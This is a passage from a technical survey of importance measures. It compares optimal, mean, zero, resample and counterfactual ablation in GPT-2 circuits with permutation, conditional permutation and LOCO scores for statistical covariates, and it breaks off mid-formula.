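Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done on a task without a given component, a question that could equally motivate LOCO. They measure performance by closeness to the intact network's own predictions. They keep everything except the component fixed and replace the component's value with one that carries no information about the input. Because they want to know how well the model could have done, the replacement should be the one that reduces performance least.

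Write $g(x)$ for the output of the intact network and $g_c(x, a)$ for its output when a researcher holds component $c$ at the value $a$. If the replacement is a random value $A$, the loss gap is

$$\Delta(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(g_c(X, A),\, g(X))\big].$$

There is no second term to subtract, because the intact network's distance from itself is zero. Li and Janson call an ablation total if $A$ is independent of the input $X$. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's value from a minimally changed version of the same prompt, is only partial, because that value can still reveal which template the prompt came from. Optimal ablation is the total ablation that uses the constant

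$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(g_c(X, a),\, g(X))\big].$$

The case for the least damaging value rests on a distinction between two ways a replacement can harm the output. Deletion removes information about the input that the component used to pass on. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the later computation treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the other components and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

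Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be 50 per cent for each label. The loss, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both replacements remove the same information, but the second also adds false information. Spoofing can therefore happen even when the inserted value is one the component really takes.

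The proof that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than the best constant is short. Let $h(a)$ be the expected loss when the component is held at $a$. A total ablation draws a value $A$ without regard to the input, so given $A = a$, the inputs still follow their usual distribution and the expected loss is exactly $h(a)$. The overall gap is therefore an average of $h$ over the values that $A$ can take. An average cannot be smaller than the minimum, so

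$$\Delta(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A)] \ge h(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

The proof fails for partial ablations, because a replacement that depends on the input can do better than any constant.

Li and Janson conclude that if another total ablation does more damage than $a^*$, the excess is entirely due to spoofing, because $a^*$ is a constant and also carries no information about the input. They do not claim that $a^*$ removes all spoofing, since no constant is neutral if every value the component can take strongly indicates some particular input.

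### When the mean is a bad constant

Suppose a component's value $c(x)$ is $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, and the network outputs $|c(x)|\,r(x)$, where the rest of the network computes $r(x)$. Only the component's absolute value matters, so the intact network always outputs $r(x)$. Mean ablation sets the component to 0, a value it never takes, and the output becomes 0 for every input. Setting it to 1 instead leaves every output unchanged, so the optimal loss gap is zero.

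Resample ablation would also have been harmless here, because it inserts either $+1$ or $-1$. But if the network outputs $c(x)$ itself, resampling inserts the wrong sign half the time, and the average squared error is 2. The best constant is then the mean, with an error of 1. Li and Janson show that the mean is always optimal if the later computation is linear in the component and the loss is squared error. So neither mean nor resample ablation is safe in general, while the optimal constant adapts to how the later parts of the network use the value.

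In the first of these two networks, the component gets a score of zero under optimal ablation, even though the network depends on it in the sense that setting it to zero wipes out the output. The score is zero because optimal ablation measures only information about the input that affects the output, and the component passes no such information to the rest of the network.

In a real network, $a^*$ has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent. The search may stop short of the optimum, which would make the measured gap on new data too large.

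### Results on indirect object identification

Li and Janson compared six replacement methods on the indirect object task, separately scoring each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. Their counterfactual prompts replace the names with random, distinct ones. Counterfactual mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over such prompts.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
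|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof guarantees that the optimal gap is no larger than the gap for any other total ablation, so the measurements add only how much smaller it is. If all of the excess over the optimal gap is spoofing, then spoofing makes up about two thirds of the median component's mean-ablation score and almost nine tenths of its zero-ablation score. If the network were linear in each component and the loss were squared error, the optimal gap would equal the mean-ablation gap and be half the resample gap.

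The rank correlation of 0.907, which the proof doesn't guarantee, is evidence that optimal ablation orders components much as counterfactual ablation does, without needing hand-built counterfactual prompts. This agreement doesn't show that either ordering is correct, because there is no known truth to compare them with. The two gaps are almost equal for the median component, but the average optimal gap is only 12 per cent of the average counterfactual gap, so counterfactual ablation must do far more damage than optimal ablation for a minority of components.

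Li and Janson also searched for circuits, ablating every edge outside the circuit. With 1,000 of the network's 32,491 edges kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32 per cent lower than the best one under counterfactual ablation and 62 per cent lower than the best one under mean ablation. The circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand also compared better with automatically found circuits under optimal ablation. An automatic search could reduce its loss by only 29 per cent without adding edges, whereas under the other methods the search found circuits with fewer edges and about 85 per cent less loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods give a sound circuit a higher loss because of spoofing by the parts outside it.

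### Later tests and objections

The main later test is less favourable to optimal ablation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation. One metric measures how far circuits of many sizes are from reproducing the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, mean ablation 0.29 and optimal ablation 0.30, while random circuits scored 0.75. A second metric rewards circuits for performing the task well. On that metric, optimal ablation scored 0.95, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation and 1.20 for counterfactual ablation. In a small Qwen model, however, optimal and mean ablation scored almost the same on the second metric.

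These results do not settle whether optimal ablation measures importance better. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit by counterfactual ablation, which they note favours circuits found with counterfactual ablation. They also learned the constants for one component at a time and used them in edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effect of each edge from gradients. Li and Janson had ruled out that combination, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated. In the benchmark, optimal ablation took too long to run on the larger models. Mueller and colleagues did not repeat the one-component comparison, and the ratios of 11.1, 33.0 and 17.7 per cent do not seem to have been replicated elsewhere.

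Later papers support the broader finding that the replacement value has a large effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used single ablations to rank heads and pick out the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. The ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), circuits kept the model's prediction in 33 per cent of cases when everything outside them was set to zero, but in only 3 per cent when it was resampled.

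That second result also counts against treating the mildest replacement as the most accurate. According to *Through the Looking Glass*, zero is mild for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Most of what a model adds at a token position pushes away from the token it finally predicts, and zeroing the other components removes this opposition. Optimal ablation is partly protected from this error because its loss also penalises outputs more confident than the original. But a constant chosen to keep the loss low could still compensate for something else missing. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, since a network that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

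*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes the opposite approach to optimal ablation. It splits a model's weights into parts and requires the output to stay about the same when the parts labelled unimportant are ablated to varying degrees, including in combinations chosen by gradient ascent to do the most damage. This test is much harder to pass because it searches for any permitted ablation that does harm, whereas a small optimal gap shows only that at least one constant can replace the component. Optimal ablation suits measuring how much information a component contributes, while the adversarial test is better for checking a claim that the component can be ignored.

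*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a problem with using any constant as the replacement value. The paper studies pairs of statements, one true and one false, and places each replacement value on a scale for its pair. On this scale, $+1$ is the component's normal value for the statement given to the model, $-1$ is its value for the other statement in the pair, and 0 is halfway between. The same constant falls at different points on the scale for different pairs.

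For example, suppose a component outputs 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, and 5 and 3 for a second pair. Holding the output at 2 is neutral for the first pair. For the true statement in the second pair, this value is at $-2$ on the scale, so it signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does. For the false statement, it is at $+2$ and exaggerates the correct signal. The neutral value for the second pair is 4, but a replacement that changes from pair to pair carries information about the input and is no longer a total ablation. In this example, no uninformative replacement is neutral for every prompt. Ahmad and colleagues did not test optimal constants, but their scale applies to any constant.

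Optimal ablation has not become standard practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it but uses zero ablation, with mean ablation as a check. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and acknowledges that this method can push a model outside its normal range in an unprincipled way.

### Refitted and frozen models

Refitting the whole model can give a very different score from fitting a single constant, as the linear model with $\beta_1 = 1$ shows. If we freeze the function $\beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$ and replace $X_1$ with a constant, the best constant is the mean, 0, and the squared error rises by $\beta_1^2 = 1$ at every correlation. The LOCO score falls to 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99, because refitting raises the weight on $X_2$ to make up for the missing variable. Replacing $X_1$ with $\rho X_2$ in the frozen function would have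 the same effect as refitting, so in this model the two scores differ only in whether the replacement may depend on $X_2$.

This matters more for network components, which often duplicate one another. Suppose that two components always have the same value, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the network outputs their average. Ablating both with the best constants makes the output 0, so the mean squared error is 1. Ablating one halves the output, so the mean squared error is $\tfrac14$. LOCO gives each component a score of zero, because a network retrained without one would put its full weight on the other. With ten identical components, ablating one would give a mean squared error of only $\tfrac{1}{100}$, and LOCO would still give zero.

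For a frozen network, the score of a quarter is the better answer, because the network uses both components and its output changes if one stops working. The LOCO score of zero is correct if the question is whether another network trained without the component could do as well, which matters to an engineer who plans to prune a network and retrain it. But someone who wants to know how an existing model reaches its answers would learn nothing about either component from two scores of zero.

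Researchers could also train the network from the start to cope with missing parts. Dropout, which sets random components to zero during training, trains the later parts of a network to treat zero as missing information. Zero ablation would then cause little spoofing. Li and Janson object that such training also favors spreading each computation over many components, which lowers the importance of each one. This would make the network harder to interpret, even though the measurement would be more accurate.

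Some adjustment is still possible with the weights frozen, because the constants are fitted. In GPT-2 small, a head's output has 64 dimensions before its final linear map and an MLP block's output has 768, so one constant vector for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks adds up to 18,432 fitted numbers. That is far fewer than the model's more than 100 million weights, but it gives a circuit search more freedom than a single ablation has. Li and Janson limit this freedom by using the same constant on all the ablated edges that leave a component, partly because separate constants might increase the network's computational capacity.

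## Replacing a part with other values: permutation, conditional permutation and resampled activations

Optimal ablation holds a component at one constant. Researchers more often replace the value of a variable or component with the value it takes in another example. Breiman's permutation score does this with covariates, and resample ablation does it with network components. The inserted value is always a real one, but it may be inconsistent with the other values, in which case the function receives a combination that never occurred in training.

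### Marginal permutation and extrapolation

When covariates are related, shuffling one of them across the test data produces many rows that describe impossible cases. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) mention a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the predictions for them depend on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

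Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation where the outcome is a weighted sum of ten covariates plus a little noise. The first five covariates have a weight of 1, and the others have weights between 0 and 1.5. Only the first two are correlated, at 0.9. With 2,000 observations, the permutation scores of random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a covariate with a weight of 1.2. The permutation scores of a linear regression ranked all ten by their weights. The regression extrapolates just as far, but its predictions stay accurate because the true relationship is linear.

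In a smaller example, a forest predicts an outcome that is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. Shuffling $X_2$ can produce rows with a high $X_1$ and a low $X_2$, which lie in a corner without data. Each tree predicts there by averaging training cases from a neighbouring region, where both covariates may be high or both may be low, depending on the tree's splits. Shuffling the irrelevant $X_2$ therefore changes the forest's predictions. Neural networks have a different problem, which is that their predictions are unstable where there is no data. Across 100 networks trained on data of this kind, the predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data, and this variation adds to the score.

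Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had already found that random forest importance scores favour correlated covariates. They explained that trees tend to split on these covariates, and that permuting a covariate without conditioning on the others then raises the correlated covariates' scores further.

The distortion can be very large in real data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to house values in Boston. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so the model's predictions on the shuffled rows were much worse than always guessing the average. When they allowed only replacements that were consistent with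 the other covariates, the increase fell to 0.72. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected, probably because a forest only averages training outcomes and so cannot predict a value outside their range.

### Conditional permutation step by step

Strobl and colleagues proposed to shuffle a covariate only among cases that are similar on the other covariates. Their version uses the split points of a random forest to define which cases are similar, so it works only for forests. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, describe a procedure for any fitted model $\hat\mu$:

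1. Train a second model, such as a random forest, to predict covariate $j$ from all the other covariates.
2. For each test case, subtract the predicted value of the covariate from its actual value. The difference is the residual, the part that the other covariates do not account for.
3. Shuffle the residuals across the test cases.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the predicted value, which gives a rebuilt covariate.
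5. Run $\hat\mu$, without refitting it, on the rebuilt data and subtract its original loss from its new loss.
6. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the differences.

Suppose a patient's other blood measurements predict an iron level of 80 and the actual level is 95, so the residual is 15. If the shuffle gives this patient another patient's residual of −5, the rebuilt level is 75, which differs from the original but is still plausible for this patient.

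Conditional permutation also corrects an error that more test data cannot remove. Suppose the outcome is $X_2$ plus noise, and $X_1$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_2$. A regression on a finite training set might give $0.2 X_1 + 0.8 X_2$. If both covariates have variance 1, shuffling $X_1$ raises the expected squared error by $2 \times 0.2 \times (1 - 0.8) \times 0.9 = 0.072$. Chamma and colleagues derive the general formula for linear models and show that the score does not approach zero as the test set grows, because the training set is fixed and so is the error in the coefficients. Conditional permutation gives exactly zero in this example. $X_1$ adds no information about the outcome once $X_2$ is known, so the rebuilt data have the same distribution as the original and the model's expected loss is the same on both.

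Chamma and colleagues tested both kinds of permutation with neural networks on 300 simulated cases. The 100 covariates came in ten blocks, with a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 within each block, and five covariates affected the outcome. At a 5 per cent threshold, a valid test should flag about 5 per cent of the irrelevant covariates. Conditional permutation stayed at that rate at every correlation, while marginal permutation exceeded it as the correlation rose. In further simulations with a correlation of 0.8, sample sizes from 100 to 1,000 and five kinds of outcome, only conditional permutation kept to 5 per cent. Yet the two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant covariates above irrelevant ones, so the main fault of marginal permutation in these simulations was that it gave irrelevant covariates nonzero scores.

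The benefit of conditional permutation depends on how strongly the covariates are correlated. Both methods kept to the 5 per cent rate in a test with simulated outcomes and 671 real covariates from UK Biobank, a large health study, since most of the correlations there are low. With real outcomes, the methods sometimes disagreed. Marginal permutation flagged 66 brain measurements as important for predicting age, but conditional permutation did not flag 16 of them, and nobody knows which method is right about those 16.

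Whether a flagged covariate is a false positive also depends on the hypothesis. Blesch and colleagues write the two hypotheses as

$$H_0^{M}: X_j \perp \{Y, X_{-j}\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_0^{C}: X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The first is false as soon as $X_j$ is correlated with any other covariate, so a marginal test that flags such a covariate has made no mistake about $H_0^M$. The mistake is to read the result as evidence against $H_0^C$. A letter on random-forest terminology, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, similarly says that high scores for merely correlated covariates are "not outright wrong", although users who are familiar with regression coefficients may not expect them.

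Conditional permutation can still produce impossible values if the second model describes the data badly. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with two covariates that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. If the predicted value is 0.98 and the shuffled residual is 0.05, the rebuilt value is 1.03, outside the range. They therefore convert each covariate to a normal scale by rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert back. The rebuilt rows then have the right joint distribution if the converted covariates are jointly normal. Real data may not meet this condition, and the choice of method can change the score greatly. On the Boston data, replacing the zoning variable with a knockoff copy made on the same normal scale gave a score of 54, compared with 0.72 for shuffled residuals.

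### Where the factor of two comes from

In the linear example from the previous section, with a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the importance of $X_1$ is 0.19 under LOCO, 0.38 under conditional permutation and 2 under marginal permutation.

To derive these numbers, let $f(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ be the best predictor under squared error, and write $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$. Let $\tilde X$ be the covariates after a random draw has replaced $X_j$. The error after the replacement is $\varepsilon + f(X) - f(\tilde X)$. The draw does not depend on $Y$, and $\varepsilon$ averages zero at every $X$, so the cross term vanishes when we square this and take the mean. The permutation score is therefore

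$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(\tilde X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - f(\tilde X))^2\big].$$

In a conditional permutation, $f(X)$ and $f(\tilde X)$ are two independent draws from the same distribution once the other covariates are given. The expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so

$$\psi_{\text{cond}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

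LOCO uses the best predictor without $X_j$, which is the average of $f(X)$ given the other covariates. Its extra error is the variance around that average, so

$$\psi_{\text{LOCO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big] = \tfrac12\,\psi_{\text{cond}}.$$

The factor of two arises because replacing $X_j$ with an average only removes its information, while replacing it with a random draw also adds noise of the same variance. The table lists the rise in squared error in the linear example for four different replacements for $X_1$, with the function unchanged.

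| Replacement for $X_1$ | Average inserted | Random draw inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without regard to $X_2$ | 1 (mean ablation) | 2 (marginal permutation) |
| Chosen given $X_2$ | 0.19 (same as LOCO) | 0.38 (conditional permutation) |

The relation between LOCO and conditional permutation holds for any function $f$ and any amount of noise, provided that the loss is squared error, the draws come exactly from the conditional distribution, and the model is the best predictor. Hooker and Mentch prove it for linear regression, and Borgonovo and colleagues prove it for any model that predicts perfectly. It fails for other losses. In the earlier example where $Y$ is 1 when two fair coins differ, permuting one coin and dropping it both lower accuracy by 0.5, so the factor is one. Permuting the coin raises squared error by 0.5 and dropping it raises squared error by 0.25, so the factor for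 that loss is two.

Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, write that conditional permutation and LOCO have the same population target. Under squared error, the two targets give the same ranking, but the conditional permutation score is twice the LOCO score, so comparing them across studies requires halving the conditional permutation score.

The values 2 and 0.38 differ because they have different estimands, which is easy to overlook, as two papers on the same test case show. Hooker and Mentch judge a method by whether it ranks covariates by their coefficients, so they expect the two correlated covariates to tie with the others whose coefficient is 1. Borgonovo and colleagues reuse the simulation but take the conditional score as the truth, so the correct score for each correlated covariate falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to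 0.9. Marginal permutation of a linear regression gives a score that stays near 0.167, which is right by Hooker and Mentch's standard but wrong by that of Borgonovo and colleagues.

### Resample ablation is marginal permutation

Resample ablation runs the network on a prompt $X$ with the component set to $M(X')$, the value it takes on another prompt $X'$ drawn independently. In a table with one row per prompt and one column per component, shuffling the component's column across the rows similarly pairs each prompt with the component's value from a random other prompt. The one difference is that in resample ablation, later components take the altered value as input and compute new values instead of keeping their old ones.

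Resample ablation therefore has the same weakness as marginal permutation. In the prompt about Mary and John, a head that normally passes on information about these names might receive a value from a prompt about Paul and Susan in another template, while the rest of the network still carries information about Mary, John and the original sentence structure.

A hand-made counterfactual input avoids part of this conflict. If the researcher changes the names but keeps the template, the inserted value comes from a prompt with the same grammar, length and word positions, so it is roughly a conditional draw given the template. It is only approximate because the researcher's rule for writing counterfactuals determines the distribution, and that rule may not match how names vary in ordinary text. The inserted value also doesn't fit the original names, which the other components still represent.

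Both methods draw $X'$ at random from the prompts with $S(X') = S(X)$, where $S(X)$ is some summary of the prompt $X$, and replace $M(X)$ with $M(X')$. In resample ablation $S$ is the same for every prompt, and in ablation with a counterfactual from the same template $S$ is the template.

### Interventions that leave the natural distribution

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, ask when swapping values between real activations produces an activation that could not occur naturally. Suppose that a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points $(0.9, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.9)$ both lie inside it, at a distance of 0.95 from the origin. If we combine the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second point, we get $(0.9, 0.9)$, which lies outside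 the disc at a distance of 1.27. In the worst case, a swap between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, at a distance of $\sqrt2$.

Grant and colleagues prove that a set is closed under every such swap exactly when it contains all combinations of the values its coordinates can take. If the set is also convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The theorem applies to covariates as well, since a table row is also a list of coordinates. It does not determine how often swaps produce points outside the set. For two points drawn uniformly from the disc, a direct calculation shows that the swapped point falls outside with probability $\tfrac12 - 4/\pi^2$, or about 9 per cent.

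Grant and colleagues then measured three real interventions in language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, and another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in activation space to swap between two inputs so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They compared activations using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other, even though such interventions often change the model's behaviour as intended.

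Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer's weights map a direction to zero, a change along it has no effect on that layer's output. Grant and colleagues also construct a small circuit where divergence is misleading. One of its units outputs $\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero on every natural input. To turn a class-B activation, $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, into class A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The result is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. This unit now outputs 0.5, the other units output zero, and the circuit classifies the activation as A. The patch therefore produces the intended class through a unit that plays no part in classifying natural inputs as A.

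### Detecting harmful divergence

In a real network, nobody knows which successful patches work this way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added artificial pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt and fire only when an intervention pushes later activity out of its natural range. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to identify which successful interventions depended on them. The two tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

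In Liu and Chen's tests, a large distance between the altered activation and the natural ones was a poor warning sign that a success came from the wrong mechanism. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well distance separates wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They tested the distance to the nearest natural activation and a related distance used by Grant and colleagues, and neither scored above 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were typically closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that an artificial pathway lets a small change alter the model's decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

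Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for correlations among the activations, was inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82. This is a problem for the tool described in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which labels a patch harmful if its Mahalanobis distance and its effect are both large. Patches that changed the answer always have a substantial effect, so for these patches the label depends mostly on the distance.

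Liu and Chen had more success with a test of later activity. They reran each intervention with the later neurons confined to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test's AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the artificial pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual, much as when a covariate is shuffled. Moving the activity towards nearby natural combinations before the test raised the AUC in this case to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most settings, but not on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small or Qwen2.5-7B.

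In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. However, the check used to measure this mostly misses interventions that rely on unusual combinations of activity. It detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when the artificial pathways used out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent when they used unusual combinations. Interventions found by optimisation, such as those from DAS, need more caution than simple patches. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on models with out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes used those pathways.

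### Why the full conditional distribution fails inside a network

Statisticians avoid implausible combinations by drawing the component's value conditional on the values of all the other components. If the other components completely determine that value, the draw returns the original value and the component scores zero. A network has no randomness between its layers, so every component computed from earlier ones scores zero, even one whose failure would ruin the output.

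Chamma and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding problem for covariates, which is that two very highly correlated ones both get a conditional importance of zero. They recommend eliminating such cases before the analysis, but doing so in a network would remove nearly every component.

Using an approximate conditional distribution does not solve the problem. Suppose a regression predicts a neuron from the rest of its layer and leaves 1 per cent of the neuron's variance unexplained. If the neuron has variance 1 and enters the output with a coefficient of 1, shuffling the residuals gives a score of 0.02. A better regression that leaves 0.1 per cent unexplained gives 0.002. For covariates, the residual variance usually has a lower limit above zero. Temperature, for example, varies for reasons other than season. When the other components determine the neuron exactly, the limit is zero, and the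 score measures only how well the regression fits.

Fixing only some of the network can leave a component free to vary. If a researcher holds the residual stream fixed at the last token position, an MLP neuron that reads the stream there cannot vary, because an MLP works on one position at a time. An attention head at that position still can, because it also reads earlier positions. Comparing their scores would make the head look more important for a reason unrelated to how much the output depends on either.

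### Choosing what to hold fixed

A conditional score for a component is therefore meaningful only if the researcher states what they held fixed. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) sets a precedent in random forests by turning a threshold in the algorithm into a setting that makes the score more conditional or more marginal. For a network, the natural thing to hold fixed is a summary of the prompt, because the researcher can read and control it.

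Suppose a component's value is $T + N$, where $T$ depends on the template and has variance 3, and $N$ depends on the names and has variance 1. $T$ and $N$ are independent with mean zero, and the output includes the component with a coefficient of 1. If we measure squared distance from the original output, the score is twice the variance that remains once $S$ is fixed.

| Held fixed | Replacement comes from | Score | What the score measures |
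|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any prompt | 8 | all the information the component passes on |
| Template | same template, any names | 2 | information about the names |
| Names | same names, any template | 6 | information about the template |
| Template and names | a prompt that matches on both | 0 | anything else |

The first row suits a search for components that matter at all, but it creates the most implausible combinations. The second row is better for studying how the model finds the indirect object, since a component that only tracks sentence structure would score zero. The third row can test whether the component carries only the names. If it does, replacing its value with one from a prompt with the same names should change nothing, but the score is 6, so it must carry other information.

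Causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, works like the third row because it resamples activations from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Liu and Chen say this keeps tests on the natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list the method among those that introduce divergent activations on purpose. Both descriptions are partly right, because each inserted value is natural but the combination of values may not be.

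Finer summaries make the combinations more plausible but leave fewer prompts to draw from. If a group has $k$ prompts and the draw can return the original one, the expected score is multiplied by $1 - 1/k$, which halves it when $k = 2$. Excluding the original prompt from the draw removes this bias, but then a group with only one prompt has no replacement. If every prompt is alone in its group and can be drawn as its own replacement, the score is zero for every component, just as it is when the researcher holds all the other components fixed.

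## Sharing credit among correlated parts: decorrelation, grouping and Shapley values

LOCO and conditional permutation give a variable credit only for information that the other variables lack. If two variables carry the same information, each can score near zero even though the pair is essential. If both coefficients are 1 in the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the covariates together explain a variance of $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8$, but LOCO gives each of them only 0.19. A researcher who dropped both because of their low scores would lose all of that explained variance.

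Statisticians have three main ways to handle correlated variables. They define importance as if the variables were independent, score correlated variables together, or average a variable's contribution over all subsets of the other variables. Each method also changes what the score measures.

### Importance as if the variables were independent

Verdinelli and Wasserman define decorrelated LOCO as the value LOCO would take if the variable were independent of the others. Let $X$ be the variable, $Z$ all the others, and $\mu(x, z)$ the average outcome given both. Imagine a population where $X$ and $Z$ keep their separate distributions and $Y$ depends on them as before, but $X$ and $Z$ are independent. The best predictor without $X$ is then $\mu_0(z) = \int \mu(x, z)\,p(x)\,dx$, and the importance of $X$ is

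$$\psi_{\text{dec}} = \iint \big(\mu(x, z) - \mu_0(z)\big)^2\, p(x)\,p(z)\,dx\,dz.$$

In the linear model, this equals the squared coefficient times the variable's variance. Both covariates in the example score 1 at every correlation, and a covariate with a coefficient of zero scores 0. The score measures how strongly the best predictor responds to a variable, not how much worse predictions get without it.

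The formula needs values of $\mu$ at combinations of inputs that may be missing from the data. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, the functions $X_1 + X_2$, $2X_1$ and $3X_1 - X_2$ make the same prediction in every real case, but they give $X_1$ a decorrelated importance of 1, 4 and 9 respectively. No amount of data can distinguish these functions, so a confidence interval for the score would be infinitely long.

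Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer this outcome to the misleading zero that LOCO would give. Decorrelated LOCO behaves more like a regression coefficient, whose standard error grows with the correlation while its true value stays the same. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is about 2.3 times as large as it would be without correlation. They concede that the choice is a matter of opinion, but think it makes sense to say that a variable's importance can't be estimated when another variable duplicates it.

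Decorrelated LOCO is also hard to estimate when the correlation is high but not perfect. In one of their simulations, $Y$ is $5X$ plus noise, and another covariate is $3X^2$ plus noise. There are almost no data where $X$ is large and the other covariate is small, and the estimate is far too low. An influence function could in principle correct part of the bias, but it contains the ratio $p(x)p(z)/p(x,z)$, which is hardest to estimate when the correlation is strong.

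One workaround in the original paper is to leave out every covariate whose correlation with $X$ exceeds 0.5 and compute LOCO with the rest. In the linear example this would give $X_1$ a score of 3.61, because $X_1$ would also get credit for most of the effect of $X_2$. In their later paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a normalised LOCO instead:

$$\psi_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]}.$$

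Here $X$ stands for all the covariates, and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best predictor without covariate $j$. The denominator is the part of the covariate's variance that remains after predicting it from the others. In the example the denominator is 0.19, so the score is $0.19/0.19 = 1$. This version needs no extrapolation, but correlation can still distort it in nonlinear models.

### Disentangled feature importance

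Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, replace the correlated covariates with independent ones, score those, and pass the scores back. Their method has three steps:

1. Map the covariates $X$ to new coordinates $Z$ that are independent of one another. The map comes from optimal transport, which matches two distributions while moving the points as little as possible.
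2. Score each new coordinate by the variance it accounts for, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j})]$, where $\eta(Z)$ is the average outcome given $Z$. This is LOCO for the new coordinates.
3. Give each original covariate a share of these scores that depends on how strongly it varies with each coordinate.

With $S_l(z) = \mathbb{E}[X_l \mid Z = z]$, the score of covariate $l$ is

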